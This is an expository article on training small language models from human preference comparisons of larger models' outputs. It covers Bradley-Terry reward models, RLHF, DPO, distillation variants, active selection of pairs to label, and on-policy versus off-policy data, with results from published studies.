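# Training smaller language models on human judgements of larger models' outputs, and choosing which examples to judge

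## How comparisons between responses train a language model

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next fragment of a text. It writes by choosing one fragment at a time according to these probabilities. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, much of it from the internet, and then adjust it to answer requests well. Much of this adjustment relies on human judgement. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and marks the better one. The record of this choice is called a preference label, and the two responses are called the chosen response and the rejected response. Training on many of these labels makes the model more likely to produce the kind of response people choose. The best-known method of this type is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

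The model that learns from the labels can be different from the one that wrote the responses. A large model can write them, people can judge them, and a model with a tenth or a hundredth as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) can learn from the judgements. This raises the practical questions of how to train a small model on judgements of a large model's outputs, and which outputs people should judge, since they can read only a small fraction of what a large model can write.

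### Why people compare responses, and why labels are scarce

An alternative to comparing responses is to have people write ideal ones and train the model to reproduce them word by word. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT): a person writes a good summary of a forum post, for instance, and training raises the probability of exactly that summary. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes two defects of relying on SFT alone. The training objective does not distinguish between inventing a fact and picking a different synonym, since both depart from the human text. It also trains the model to imitate careless demonstrations along with good ones.

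Comparing responses is also less work than writing them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) presents as a core intuition that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to produce a good one. The chosen response doesn't have to be correct, only better than the other one.

In the summarization experiment, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI collected 64,832 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts and used them to train models of 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only had supervised fine-tuning. The models trained on comparisons wrote longer summaries, and at 6.7 billion parameters, length explained about a third of the gap between the two kinds of training. Even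 allowing for length, the small model trained on comparisons did better than the much larger supervised one.

The difficulty is the supply of labels. Lambert estimates that one human preference label in 2026 costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from an AI judge (a language model or reward model that stands in for the person) costs less than a cent. A small contract with a labelling firm costs about half a million dollars over six weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard a good share of the early batches. Each label conveys very little. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that a bare comparison leaves out how strongly the person preferred the winner and why. Labels are also noisy. Stiennon and colleagues trained and supervised their labellers closely, but the labellers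 agreed with the researchers only 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

The current method descends from *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which had people compare short stretches of an agent's behaviour and aimed to produce behaviour they preferred with as few queries to them as possible. The scarcity of labels also affects research on reducing the number needed, because a study that compares several methods on several datasets needs new labels for every run. Most recent experiments therefore get their labels from an AI judge.

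### From choices to rewards: the Bradley-Terry model

A pile of choices does not tell a training procedure how good any single response is. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response *y* to a prompt *x* has a hidden numerical quality, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of a person preferring response A to response B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

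P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ),  where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the formula gives 50%. A gap of 1 between the rewards gives 73%, and a gap of 3.5 gives 97%, or odds of about 33 to 1.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards, so adding the same amount to both changes nothing. A reward of 4 therefore has no meaning on its own, and comparisons within prompts cannot show whether a response to one prompt is better than a response to another. The formula also treats labels as partly random. When the rewards differ by 1, about 27 labels in 100 will favour the worse response even if no labeller makes a mistake. This is one form of label noise, and collecting more labels does not remove it. Model uncertainty, by contrast, is the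 doubt that more labels would remove.

The formula also assumes that preferences are consistent. Suppose A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 2.5. Then A leads C by 3.5, and the formula implies that people prefer A to C 97% of the time. Real preferences can be circular, with people preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Lambert lists this among the ways the theory and human behaviour differ, but still describes the formula as a useful approximation that often works well.

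### Fitting a reward model

Nobody can observe the rewards, so developers estimate them. They take a language model, attach a small final layer that outputs a single number, and train it on the labelled pairs. The result is a reward model. Writing y⁺ for the chosen response and y⁻ for the rejected one, the loss (the quantity that training makes as small as possible) for one pair is

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

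The expression inside σ is the difference between the reward model's current scores for the two responses, and σ converts it into the probability that the reward model gives to the person's actual choice. The negative logarithm makes the loss large when that probability is low. With equal scores the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response leads by 3.5 the loss falls to 0.03, and if it trails by 3.5 the loss is 3.53. Confident errors therefore have the most influence on training, and pairs that the reward model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have almost none.

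A reward model is useful because it can score responses no person has read. Developers can train one on tens of thousands of labels and then use it as often as they like, though its scores are trustworthy only for responses that resemble those in its training pairs.

### The RLHF objective

RLHF in its standard form has three stages: supervised fine-tuning to get a reasonable starting model, the fitting of a reward model, and then reinforcement learning, in which the language model writes responses, receives scores for them and changes so as to score higher. The model in training is called the policy, written π. A frozen copy of the starting model serves as the reference model, here written π₀. The objective is

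maximise: average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the responses the policy generates. The second is a penalty for drifting from the reference model. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another, which here is the average of log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) over the policy's own responses. The number β sets the weight of the penalty. If training has made a response 100 times as probable as it was under the reference model, the logarithm is about 4.6, so with β = 0.1 the penalty reduces that response's reward by about 0.46.

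Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering, and it keeps the policy's responses similar to those the reward model was trained on. The second reason is important when the labelled pairs came from a different model, because the small model's responses may be unlike any the reward model has scored.

### The DPO loss

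Reinforcement learning is laborious, because the policy has to keep writing new responses during training and several networks have to sit in memory together. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, starts from a known mathematical result: the policy that maximises the RLHF objective has the form

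π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

In words, the best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and multiplies each by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities for the prompt sum to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless in practice. Solving the equation for the reward, however, gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

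and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. The awkward term is identical for both responses, so it cancels. Putting what remains into the reward-model loss produces the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ( β log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) )

The first logarithm measures how much more probable the chosen response has become since the start of training, and the second does the same for the rejected one. Each, multiplied by β, acts as an implicit reward. The loss falls as the policy makes the chosen response more probable relative to the rejected one. The loss has no separate term that penalises drift. According to *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), the penalty comes from the reference model's probabilities, against which the loss measures every change.

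Rafailov and colleagues also showed that each pair's influence on the policy update is weighted in proportion to σ of the difference in implicit reward, rejected response minus chosen. At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and every pair has a weight of one half. Later, a pair that the policy ranks correctly by a margin of 3.5 in implicit reward has a weight of 0.03, while a pair that it ranks wrongly by the same margin has a weight of 0.97. Some labels therefore affect the policy far more than others, even without any deliberate choice of which pairs to label.

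One weakness of DPO is that its loss depends only on the probability of one response relative to the other, and training often lowers the probability of both, the rejected one by more. Lambert reports that DPO usually performs slightly worse than reinforcement learning in controlled comparisons, but that developers use it widely because it is much simpler.

### Whose responses the model learns from

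In distillation, a small "student" model trains to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. For example, a 1-billion-parameter student might train on 50,000 answers generated by a 70-billion-parameter teacher. The student can also train on the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of its finished text.

Training data also differ in which model wrote the responses. The data are on-policy if the 1-billion-parameter model trains on a person's choice between two of its own answers, and off-policy if the 70-billion-parameter model wrote the answers. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use "on-policy" loosely, for responses from the current family of models and not strictly from the latest version.

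Human judgements of a large model's outputs are thus off-policy for the small model from the start, and the two training methods deal with this differently. DPO adjusts the probabilities of the texts that people judged, including phrasings the student would hardly ever produce. When the model that wrote the responses is not available as the reference model, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses, which narrows the mismatch. With a reward model, the student can write its own answers and have them scored, so the reinforcement learning is on-policy even though the labels are not. However, the scores then come from a reward model trained on judgements of another model's writing.

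### Active learning and label saving

In the simplest arrangement, developers collect all their labels before training starts. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) argues that this uses expensive human feedback inefficiently, because the data cannot adapt to what the model learns during training. In active learning, developers instead use the model's current state to help decide what to label next.

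*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) describes the loop for DPO. The program draws a large batch of prompts at random, and the current model writes two responses to each. A formula called a selection rule estimates how useful a label for each candidate pair would be. Only the highest-scoring pairs go to the labeller, which in this paper was GPT-4, an AI judge. Muldrew and colleagues then return the model to its starting weights and train it on all the labels gathered so far, because they assume that labels cost more than computing. The newly trained model writes the responses in the next round. With a budget of 1,000 labels and 100 labels per round, the loop runs ten times.

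Other versions of this loop change some of its parts. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 different models to write the candidate responses and retrains a reward model after each batch. The judge is again a language model.

To test whether the selection rule is worth using, researchers compare it with a random baseline, which labels the same number of pairs drawn at random from the same candidates. They plot a learning curve for each method, showing performance against the number of labels. A common measure of performance is the win rate, the share of cases in which a judge prefers the trained model's response to that of a fixed opponent. Suppose the random baseline needs 8,000 labels to reach a win rate of 60%, and selection needs 2,000. The label saving is then a factor of four. On the graph, it is the horizontal distance between the two curves at a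 60% win rate. If the axis for labels is logarithmic, equal factors appear as equal distances.

The vertical distance between the curves is the difference in performance at a given number of labels. If the random baseline stood at 54% after 2,000 labels, selection was ahead by six points there, but converting that lead into a number of labels saved requires knowing how the baseline's curve continues. Muldrew and colleagues report a vertical difference, an average improvement of 1 to 6% in win rate. The number of labels saved can also differ between levels of performance, so a reported saving means little without the level at which it was measured.

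In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) needed fewer than 20,000 labels to bring a model with 9 billion parameters to the performance that ordinary RLHF, with all its labels collected in advance, reached with 200,000. The labels came from a reward model that they built on a much larger language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and trained on real human feedback. Their method chooses pairs differently from ordinary RLHF, but it also updates the policy continually as labels arrive and uses a different training rule, so the more than tenfold saving in labels can't be credited to the choice of pairs alone. Asghari and colleagues expect a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but they extrapolated the two methods' performance curves well beyond the experiment's 200,000 labels to get that figure.

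## Four ways to pass human judgements on to a smaller model

Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters has written two answers to each of 10,000 prompts, and people have marked the better answer in every pair. Developers can use these judgements to train a 1-billion-parameter model in four ways. They can fine-tune the small model on the chosen answers, or run DPO on the pairs. They can also fit a reward model to the labels and use its scores to train the small model on its own answers. Or they can train the large model on the labels and then distil it into the small one. These methods differ in how much of the information in each judgement the small model receives, how much computing they require, and whether developers need the large model itself or only its text.

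### Fine-tuning on the chosen responses

In the simplest method, the developers discard the 10,000 rejected answers and use the chosen ones for supervised fine-tuning of the student. They have to keep only one network of the student's size in memory, and they need only the large model's text output.

Training the student only on the chosen answers discards much of what the labellers found out. A chosen answer has the same effect on training whether it narrowly beat a good alternative or easily beat a terrible one. If both answers were poor, the student learns to reproduce the less poor one. The label hardly matters when both were good, because training on the rejected answer would have worked nearly as well.

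The early evidence from human labels bears on this route only indirectly. In the 2020 summarization project, the supervised models learned to imitate summaries that Reddit users had written, not model outputs that labellers had picked. Stiennon and colleagues found that a small model trained on comparisons beat a supervised model ten times its size. But the comparisons took thousands of labeller hours, and the team could not also collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations, so nobody knows how well the supervised model would have done if the same labour had gone into its training texts.

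Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on a student with 1 billion parameters, LLaMA-3.2-1B, in *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models*. They fine-tuned it on 10,000 instructions with good responses, then applied each method to DPO-MIX-7K, a set of pairs labelled by AI judges. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades answers from 1 to 10, the student's grade rose from 3.29 to 3.34 with further supervised fine-tuning and to 3.40 with DPO. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares the student's answers with those of a fixed opponent, fine-tuning had a slightly higher win rate than DPO, 35.7% against 33.2%. With HelpSteer2, a dataset rated by people, fine-tuning lowered the MT-Bench grade to 3.13 while DPO raised it to 3.38, and the two win rates were almost equal. For a model this small, learning from the rejected answers as well, as DPO does, brought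 only a modest and uneven benefit.

Fine-tuning on chosen responses is most useful as a first stage, when the student cannot yet write answers like the ones people judged. Most experiments with the other routes begin with some form of supervised fine-tuning.

### Running DPO on the labelled pairs

DPO uses the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones. The developers first fine-tune the student on the chosen answers and freeze a copy as the reference model. They record the probability this copy gives to each answer in every pair, then train the student with the DPO loss. The student doesn't have to generate answers during training, and the large model can be a commercial system whose internals the developers can't access.

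The chat model Zephyr (2023) is the best-known case with AI labels. According to Gao and colleagues, its developers gathered responses from several large language models, had GPT-4 rank them, and trained Zephyr on the rankings with DPO. The developers of another model, Starling, also had GPT-4 rank responses, but used the rankings to fit a reward model for reinforcement learning.

DPO also works on human judgements of another company's model. In 2022 Anthropic published a large set of human comparisons between answers from its AI assistants, some collected for helpfulness and some for harmlessness. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Zayats and colleagues, 2024) ran DPO on the helpfulness comparisons. With Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the AI judge, the resulting model beat the fine-tuned model it started from in 64.2% of cases and lost in 34.8%.

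DPO may help smaller students less. In a preliminary experiment by Gao and colleagues, it raised the MT-Bench grade of a 7-billion-parameter model by 0.34 and of a 1.8-billion-parameter model by 0.07, but lowered that of a 500-million-parameter model by 0.02. They attribute this to the limited capacity of small models. However, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Capturing Nuanced Preferences* that DPO clearly improved students with 2 and 3 billion parameters, raising their win rates on a later version of AlpacaEval by about four points. The two papers used different models and tests, so their results don't establish a size below which DPO stops helping.

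DPO suits developers who have preference pairs, little computing power and no access to the large model. It does not reduce the mismatch between what the student writes and the texts it trains on. How much this matters depends on who wrote the responses, which the next section discusses.

### Fitting a reward model and letting the student practise

Developers can also fit a reward model to the 10,000 labelled pairs. The student then generates its own answers, the reward model scores them, and the student learns from those scores by reinforcement learning instead of training on the large model's answers. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes answers that scored better than expected more probable and keeps each update small. It needs an additional network, the value function, to predict the expected score.

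This route takes a lot of computation. Stiennon and colleagues made the reward model, the policy and the value function the same size. Reinforcement learning for their 6.7-billion-parameter model took about 320 GPU-days, equivalent to running one graphics processor for 320 days.

But the reward model does not have to be the same size as the student, because developers need it only during training. A larger one can get more from the same labels. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 human comparisons. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on unseen ones by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the model raised it by about 1.8. At those rates, doubling the model's size helped about as much as tripling the number of comparisons. A larger reward model therefore suits a project with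 few labels and plenty of computing power, and it adds no computation once the student is in use.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained InstructGPT models with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, all against a reward model with 6 billion. The smallest model therefore learned from a reward model more than four times its size, and the largest from one about thirty times smaller than itself. They chose 6 billion because it saved computing and because training a reward model with 175 billion parameters could be unstable.

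About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons, but these overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data, so they processed all the comparisons for a prompt as one unit. Reinforcement learning then used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The reward model extends the contractors' judgements to new prompts, which fine-tuning and DPO on a fixed set of pairs can't do.

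The contractors ranked responses from InstructGPT's own family of models. Most came from supervised models, which were versions of GPT-3 fine-tuned on demonstrations, and some came from policies already trained with PPO. The project used the reward model trained on these rankings for models of every size, so InstructGPT was not a clear example of a small model learning from judgements of a larger model's outputs.

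The paper became famous because labellers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. GPT-3 had received no fine-tuning, while InstructGPT had learned from both demonstrations and comparisons, so the result does not isolate the effect of the comparisons. Unmodified GPT-3 did worst overall. A well-chosen prompt improved its outputs, fine-tuning on demonstrations improved them further, and training on comparisons gave the best results. Contractors who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as those who had.

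The smallest model's gains also came with losses. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often elicit common falsehoods, the PPO-trained models generally did better than GPT-3, but the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size. Ouyang and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning lowered performance on several standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, and they reversed most of the decline by mixing ordinary text prediction into the training. Anthropic's 2022 study of its helpfulness and harmlessness data is usually cited for the idea that this "alignment tax" particularly affects small models. Gao and colleagues cite it for the finding that a small model's performance across various tasks can decline after RLHF, and they contrast this with the "alignment bonus" they seek.

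Training against a reward model makes sense when there are many prompts but few labels. The student trains on its own answers, so it learns to choose among answers it can write. It may also learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates, a risk covered in a later section.

### Matching reward differences without reinforcement learning

Reward model distillation uses a reward model without reinforcement learning, and addresses a defect of training on binary labels. Even if one labeller only slightly preferred answer A to answer B, the DPO loss for that pair keeps falling as the implicit reward of A rises further above that of B. Fisch and colleagues prove that when no response appears in more than one pair, and the policy can adjust each response freely, the loss reaches its minimum only when the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's becomes infinite. The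 setting β affects only how fast training approaches a minimum. Some minima give the chosen responses almost no probability, provided that the probability of the rejected ones goes to zero.

A reward model fitted to many labels might put the gap between A and B at 0.2, which corresponds to 55% of people preferring A. Fisch and colleagues train the policy to reproduce that number. In the notation of the previous section, the loss for a pair is

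loss = ( [ r(x, A) − r(x, B) ] − [ β log( π(A|x) / π₀(A|x) ) − β log( π(B|x) / π₀(B|x) ) ] )²

The first bracket is the reward model's gap and the second is the gap in the policy's implicit rewards. With β = 0.1 and a reward gap of 0.2, the loss is lowest when the logarithms differ by 2, so that the policy makes A about 7.4 times as probable relative to B as the reference model does. The loss rises again if the difference grows beyond 2. The policy therefore moves much more for a pair with an obvious winner than for one that people would find nearly equal.

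Once the reward model exists, the developers don't need to label the pairs. The order of the responses doesn't matter, and the developers can use any number of pairs. They compute all the scores once, before training starts, so training the student takes about as much compute as DPO. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs cover all possible prompts and responses, the policy with the lowest loss is the same one that maximises the RLHF objective. The proof holds for a reward model of any size, including one far larger than the student.

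Their experiments did not test that last possibility, since the reward models and the policies all started from the same small model, PaLM-2-XS. They fitted a reward model to human comparisons of Reddit summaries and used it to relabel the pairs. They then drew training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20% and 80% of the time. Distillation beat DPO when the longer summary won half the time or less, which ran against the preferences of the reward model that did all the labelling and grading. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, which was not distorted, the simple form of distillation and DPO each won 48.2% of direct comparisons. A variant with several reward models did slightly better than DPO. Matching reward gaps thus helps mainly when the labelled pairs are unrepresentative.

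Two other papers come closer to the case of a large reward model and a small student, and neither is very encouraging. Gao and colleagues used the method as a baseline for their 1-billion-parameter student, which scored 3.21 on MT-Bench, below both DPO and the model they had started from. Nath, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning*, tried a variant called DRDO on students with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters. The student has an extra output that predicts rewards, and training makes the gaps between these predictions match those of a reward model, which in most runs was at least as large as the student. A second term in the loss raises the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs where the student is uncertain. The reward gaps therefore influence the student's text only indirectly, through the parameters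 that both outputs share.

When trained on AI-labelled data, the students with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters won about three quarters of comparisons against models trained by other methods. The smaller students had mixed results, although only they learned from a reward model larger than themselves. The reward model that guided the training also judged the comparisons, which favours DRDO. Nath and colleagues then trained another model on human comparisons of summaries and had GPT-4o judge it on news articles, where it beat DPO about 80% of the time. They had designed DRDO for pairs on which the labellers were unsure, but its lead over DPO was no larger after training on those pairs than after training on clear ones.

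### Training the large model first and distilling it

The remaining way is to train the large model on the labels. In the preliminary experiment by Gao and colleagues, the 7-billion-parameter model gained about five times as much from DPO as the 1.8-billion-parameter model. If a large model gets more out of the same labels, it may be better to train it on them first and then have the small model learn from it. A label contains only one bit of information about a whole response, whereas a teacher model can supply a probability for every possible next token at every point in the text.

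Gao and colleagues first tried a simple version of this. They trained the teacher with DPO, then trained the student to match the teacher's next-fragment probabilities along both the chosen and the rejected responses. The rejected responses help because the teacher's probabilities at each point in a bad answer show how the teacher would have continued instead. For three different students, leaving out the rejected responses gave a win rate of about 40% or slightly less against the full method, where 50% would mean equal performance.

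Their main method, advantage-guided distillation, uses two teachers: the large model after DPO and the same model before it. For each possible next fragment *a* at a point *s* in the text, they compute

advantage(s, a) = β log( π_after(a|s) / π_before(a|s) )

This advantage is the implicit reward from DPO, applied to a single fragment instead of a whole response. It is positive if preference training made the fragment more likely and negative if it made the fragment less likely. The student writes responses in advance, and training then raises the average advantage of the fragments, weighted by the probability the student gives each one. A supervised fine-tuning term preserves the student's general abilities.

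Suppose the student assigns probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to three possible next fragments. DPO raised the teacher's probability for the first from 0.10 to 0.30, lowered it for the second from 0.20 to 0.05, and left the third at 0.40. The logarithms of the ratios of new to old probabilities are 1.10, −1.39 and 0, so their average, weighted by the student's probabilities, is about −0.47. The student can raise this average by moving probability from the second fragment to the first. The third fragment adds nothing to the average because DPO didn't change its probability, even though it is the teacher's most likely fragment. Ordinary distillation would have used part of the student's capacity to copy that 0.40.

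Removing the version of the teacher from before DPO made the students worse, especially the smaller ones. When Gao and colleagues had the student follow the aligned teacher alone, the win rate against the full method fell from 50% to 32% for a student with 500 million parameters, 37% for one with 1.8 billion and 46% for one with 7 billion.

With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, a 1-billion-parameter student trained by advantage-guided distillation scored 3.88 on MT-Bench. Combining the two methods, by starting from a student already trained to match the teacher's probabilities, raised the score to 4.02, compared with 3.40 for DPO. The teacher scored 6.26, so the combined method closed about a quarter of the initial gap between student and teacher. With the human-rated HelpSteer2 data, the combined method scored 3.99 and DPO 3.38. It also raised the 500-million-parameter student's score by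 0.21, while DPO slightly lowered it.

The developers need the large model's weights, or at least its full probabilities before and after preference training. Gao and colleagues reduced the amount of data needed by storing probabilities for only the 50 most probable fragments at each point. The teacher and the student also have to divide text into fragments the same way, because the method compares probabilities fragment by fragment.

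### Distilling a teacher's ranking of the student's responses

Preference-aligned distillation, the method of Gu and colleagues, needs no new labels. It uses an already aligned teacher model and treats the teacher's probabilities as evidence of its preferences. Human judgement therefore enters only through the teacher's earlier training.

The student writes several different responses to a prompt. The teacher rewards each response with the average log-probability it gives to the response's tokens. This reward alone would favour common wording over good content. For example, "pros and cons" would score higher than "cons and pros" because it is more common, though both mean the same thing. Gu and colleagues therefore also show the teacher all the responses as options in a multiple-choice question, and combine the reward with the probability that the teacher selects each response.

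The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to lists, then turns the rewards into a probability for every possible ranking of the responses. It picks the best response with probability proportional to exp(β · reward), then picks the next best from those left in the same way, and so on. If responses A, B and C have rewards of −0.8, −0.9 and −1.4, and β is 10, the ranking A, B, C has a probability of 72%, the ranking B, A, C has 27%, and the other four together have less than 1%. A plain label would record only that A beat B and B beat C. The student computes the same kind of distribution from its own probabilities, and training makes the two distributions more similar.

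The number of possible rankings grows quickly with the number of responses, reaching 40,320 for eight, so Gu and colleagues split the responses into small groups and train in several rounds. Two groups of four have only 48 possible rankings in total.

They also ran the method with only the teacher's most likely ranking instead of the full distribution, to measure how much it helps to know the strength of each preference. On AlpacaEval 2, using the full distribution raised the length-corrected win rate of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma student from 46.1% to 49.6%, but that of a 3-billion-parameter Llama student only from 32.7% to 33.6%. The Gemma student scored 7.02 on MT-Bench, slightly above its 9-billion-parameter teacher's 6.99, but remained well behind the teacher on AlpacaEval 2.

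### On-policy distillation and how the routes compare

Both of these 2025 methods train the student on responses it has written itself, as does on-policy distillation. In the basic form of on-policy distillation, the student writes a response, the teacher supplies its probabilities at each step, and the student is trained to match them more closely. This is meant to avoid a mismatch between training and use. A student trained only on the teacher's text hasn't been trained to continue its own, so a small error early in an answer can lead to larger ones later.

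Gu and colleagues included MiniLLM, a well-known method of this type, among their baselines. The table shows their results alongside those of Gao and colleagues on DPO-MIX-7K. AI judges scored all of them, and a dash means that the paper's main comparison did not include the method.

| Training method | Gao and colleagues: 1B Llama student, MT-Bench grade | Gu and colleagues: 2B Gemma student, AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Gu and colleagues: 3B Llama student, AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
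|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting student) | 3.29 | 39.5% | 27.8% |
| Further supervised fine-tuning | 3.34 | – | – |
| DPO | 3.40 | 43.8% | 31.4% |
| Reward model distillation | 3.21 | – | – |
| Matching the teacher's probabilities on existing text | 3.40 | 41.7% | 29.1% |
| Fine-tuning on text the teacher wrote | 3.74 | 42.9% | 29.5% |
| On-policy distillation (MiniLLM) | – | 43.0% | 30.1% |
| The paper's own method, best version | 4.02 | 49.6% | 33.6% |
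| Teacher | 6.26 | 55.3% | 37.0% |

Having the student write the responses raises its win rate by about one point over ordinary distillation. That is less than the gain from DPO, and much less than the gain from preference-aligned distillation for the Gemma student, so the kind of signal the teacher gives appears to matter more than who wrote the responses.

Gao and colleagues tested the signal more directly by comparing their method with a form of PPO they call distilled PPO. The distilled PPO student won 27.7% of comparisons against the student from advantage-guided distillation when it received one reward per response, and 40.0% when it received a reward for every fragment. A single score at the end of a response does not identify which of several hundred choices led to it, while the advantage rates every alternative at each step.

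These comparisons give the last route an advantage, since its students had a large trained teacher and the DPO students did not. Neither table of main results includes the InstructGPT recipe, which trains a small policy against a larger reward model fitted to human labels. The evidence supports distillation from an aligned teacher over DPO for students of 1 to 3 billion parameters when a suitable teacher is available, but it does not show whether distillation would also beat training against a large, well-trained reward model.

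| Route | Labels needed | Access to the teacher's probabilities | Compute | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on chosen responses | Enough to pick one good response per prompt | None | Lowest: one network of the student's size | The student copies the style and errors of the texts |
| DPO on labelled pairs | One for every training pair | None | Low: the student and a frozen copy | Texts unlike the student's own, and little gain in the smallest models |
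| Reward model and reinforcement learning | Enough to fit the reward model; further prompts need none | None | High: the student writes throughout, with several networks in memory | The student exploits errors in the reward model |
| Reward model distillation (a cheaper form of the route above) | Enough to fit the reward model; further pairs need none | None | Moderate: scoring once in advance, then about the same as DPO | The student inherits errors in the reward model |
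| Training the large model, then distilling it | Enough to align the teacher, or none if it is already aligned | Required; advantage-guided distillation needs them from before and after alignment | High if the teacher still needs training, otherwise moderate | The student inherits the teacher's faults |

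## Choosing which models write the responses to be judged

Developers have to decide which models write the responses that people compare. For a student with 1 billion parameters, both responses in a pair could come from the student, from a model with 70 billion parameters, or from a model smaller than the student. The two responses could also come from different models. Generating text costs little compared with human labels, but the choice of models can change the gain from DPO by a factor of two or three for the same number of pairs.

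### Pairs from the student and pairs from other models

The argument for on-policy pairs is that they correct errors the student makes. Suppose the student often invents citations. If it answers a prompt twice and only one answer contains an invented citation, training on a label that prefers the other answer makes the student less likely to invent citations. Two answers from a much larger model may contain no invented citations, so a label on that pair would instead teach a distinction between two good answers that the student can't write yet.

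*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, changed which model wrote the responses and kept everything else fixed. EuroLLM-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, improved on its starting point in 10 of 14 settings when it trained on its own responses. When it trained on responses from aya-3B, which has 3 billion, it never gained more than 1.7 points and often gained nothing or got slightly worse. *CroCo* attributes the difference to which model wrote the responses, not to their quality. But aya-3B's responses may have been worse because it is a smaller model, and this comparison alone can't separate the two explanations.

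Off-policy pairs can help students that are too weak to learn much from their own answers. If both of a student's answers are bad, the label can only show which is less bad, whereas another model can supply an answer the student would never have found. Off-policy labels also stay usable for longer. Fisch and colleagues trained on Anthropic's human comparisons two years after their release. On-policy labels go out of date as the student changes, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) points out that methods that keep generating new pairs during training need frequent access to a human or AI judge.

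Each argument holds for some students. In *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five models with DPO on either kind of pair. The off-policy pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of responses by many different models. The reward model PairRM labelled all the pairs, so the experiment used no human labels. The table shows the change in each student's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 after one round of training.

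| Student | Starting win rate | Change with off-policy pairs | Change with the student's own pairs | Share of comparisons the student's answers won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, 8B | 24.6% | +3.1 | +9.5 | 62% |
| Zephyr, 7B | 8.1% | +12.7 | +5.6 | 40% |
| Pythia, 6.9B | 1.8% | −0.5 | −0.8 | 22% |
| Phi-2, 2.7B | 5.8% | +0.2 | −1.6 | 23% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 5.4% | +1.8 | −0.6 | 35% |

The last column gives the result of a simple test for choosing between the two sources. For each prompt, the judge compares each of the student's two answers with each of the two off-policy answers, which makes four comparisons. If the student's answers win fewer than half of the comparisons, the student should train on the off-policy pairs. Otherwise it should train on its own pairs. (The paper's printed formula swaps the two counts, but its algorithm and results fit this reading.) The test picked the better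 source for all five students in the first round. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own pairs, when Zephyr's answers won 58% of comparisons but off-policy pairs still helped it more.

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. A weak student first needs varied examples of what the judge likes and dislikes, and a stronger one needs good responses close to the best it can write. They tested this on Zephyr with a third set of pairs, written entirely by Llama-3, which were better than the UltraFeedback pairs but less varied. In the first round, these pairs raised Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, less than half as much as UltraFeedback did. After a round on UltraFeedback, the Llama-3 pairs raised it by another 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for a second round on UltraFeedback.

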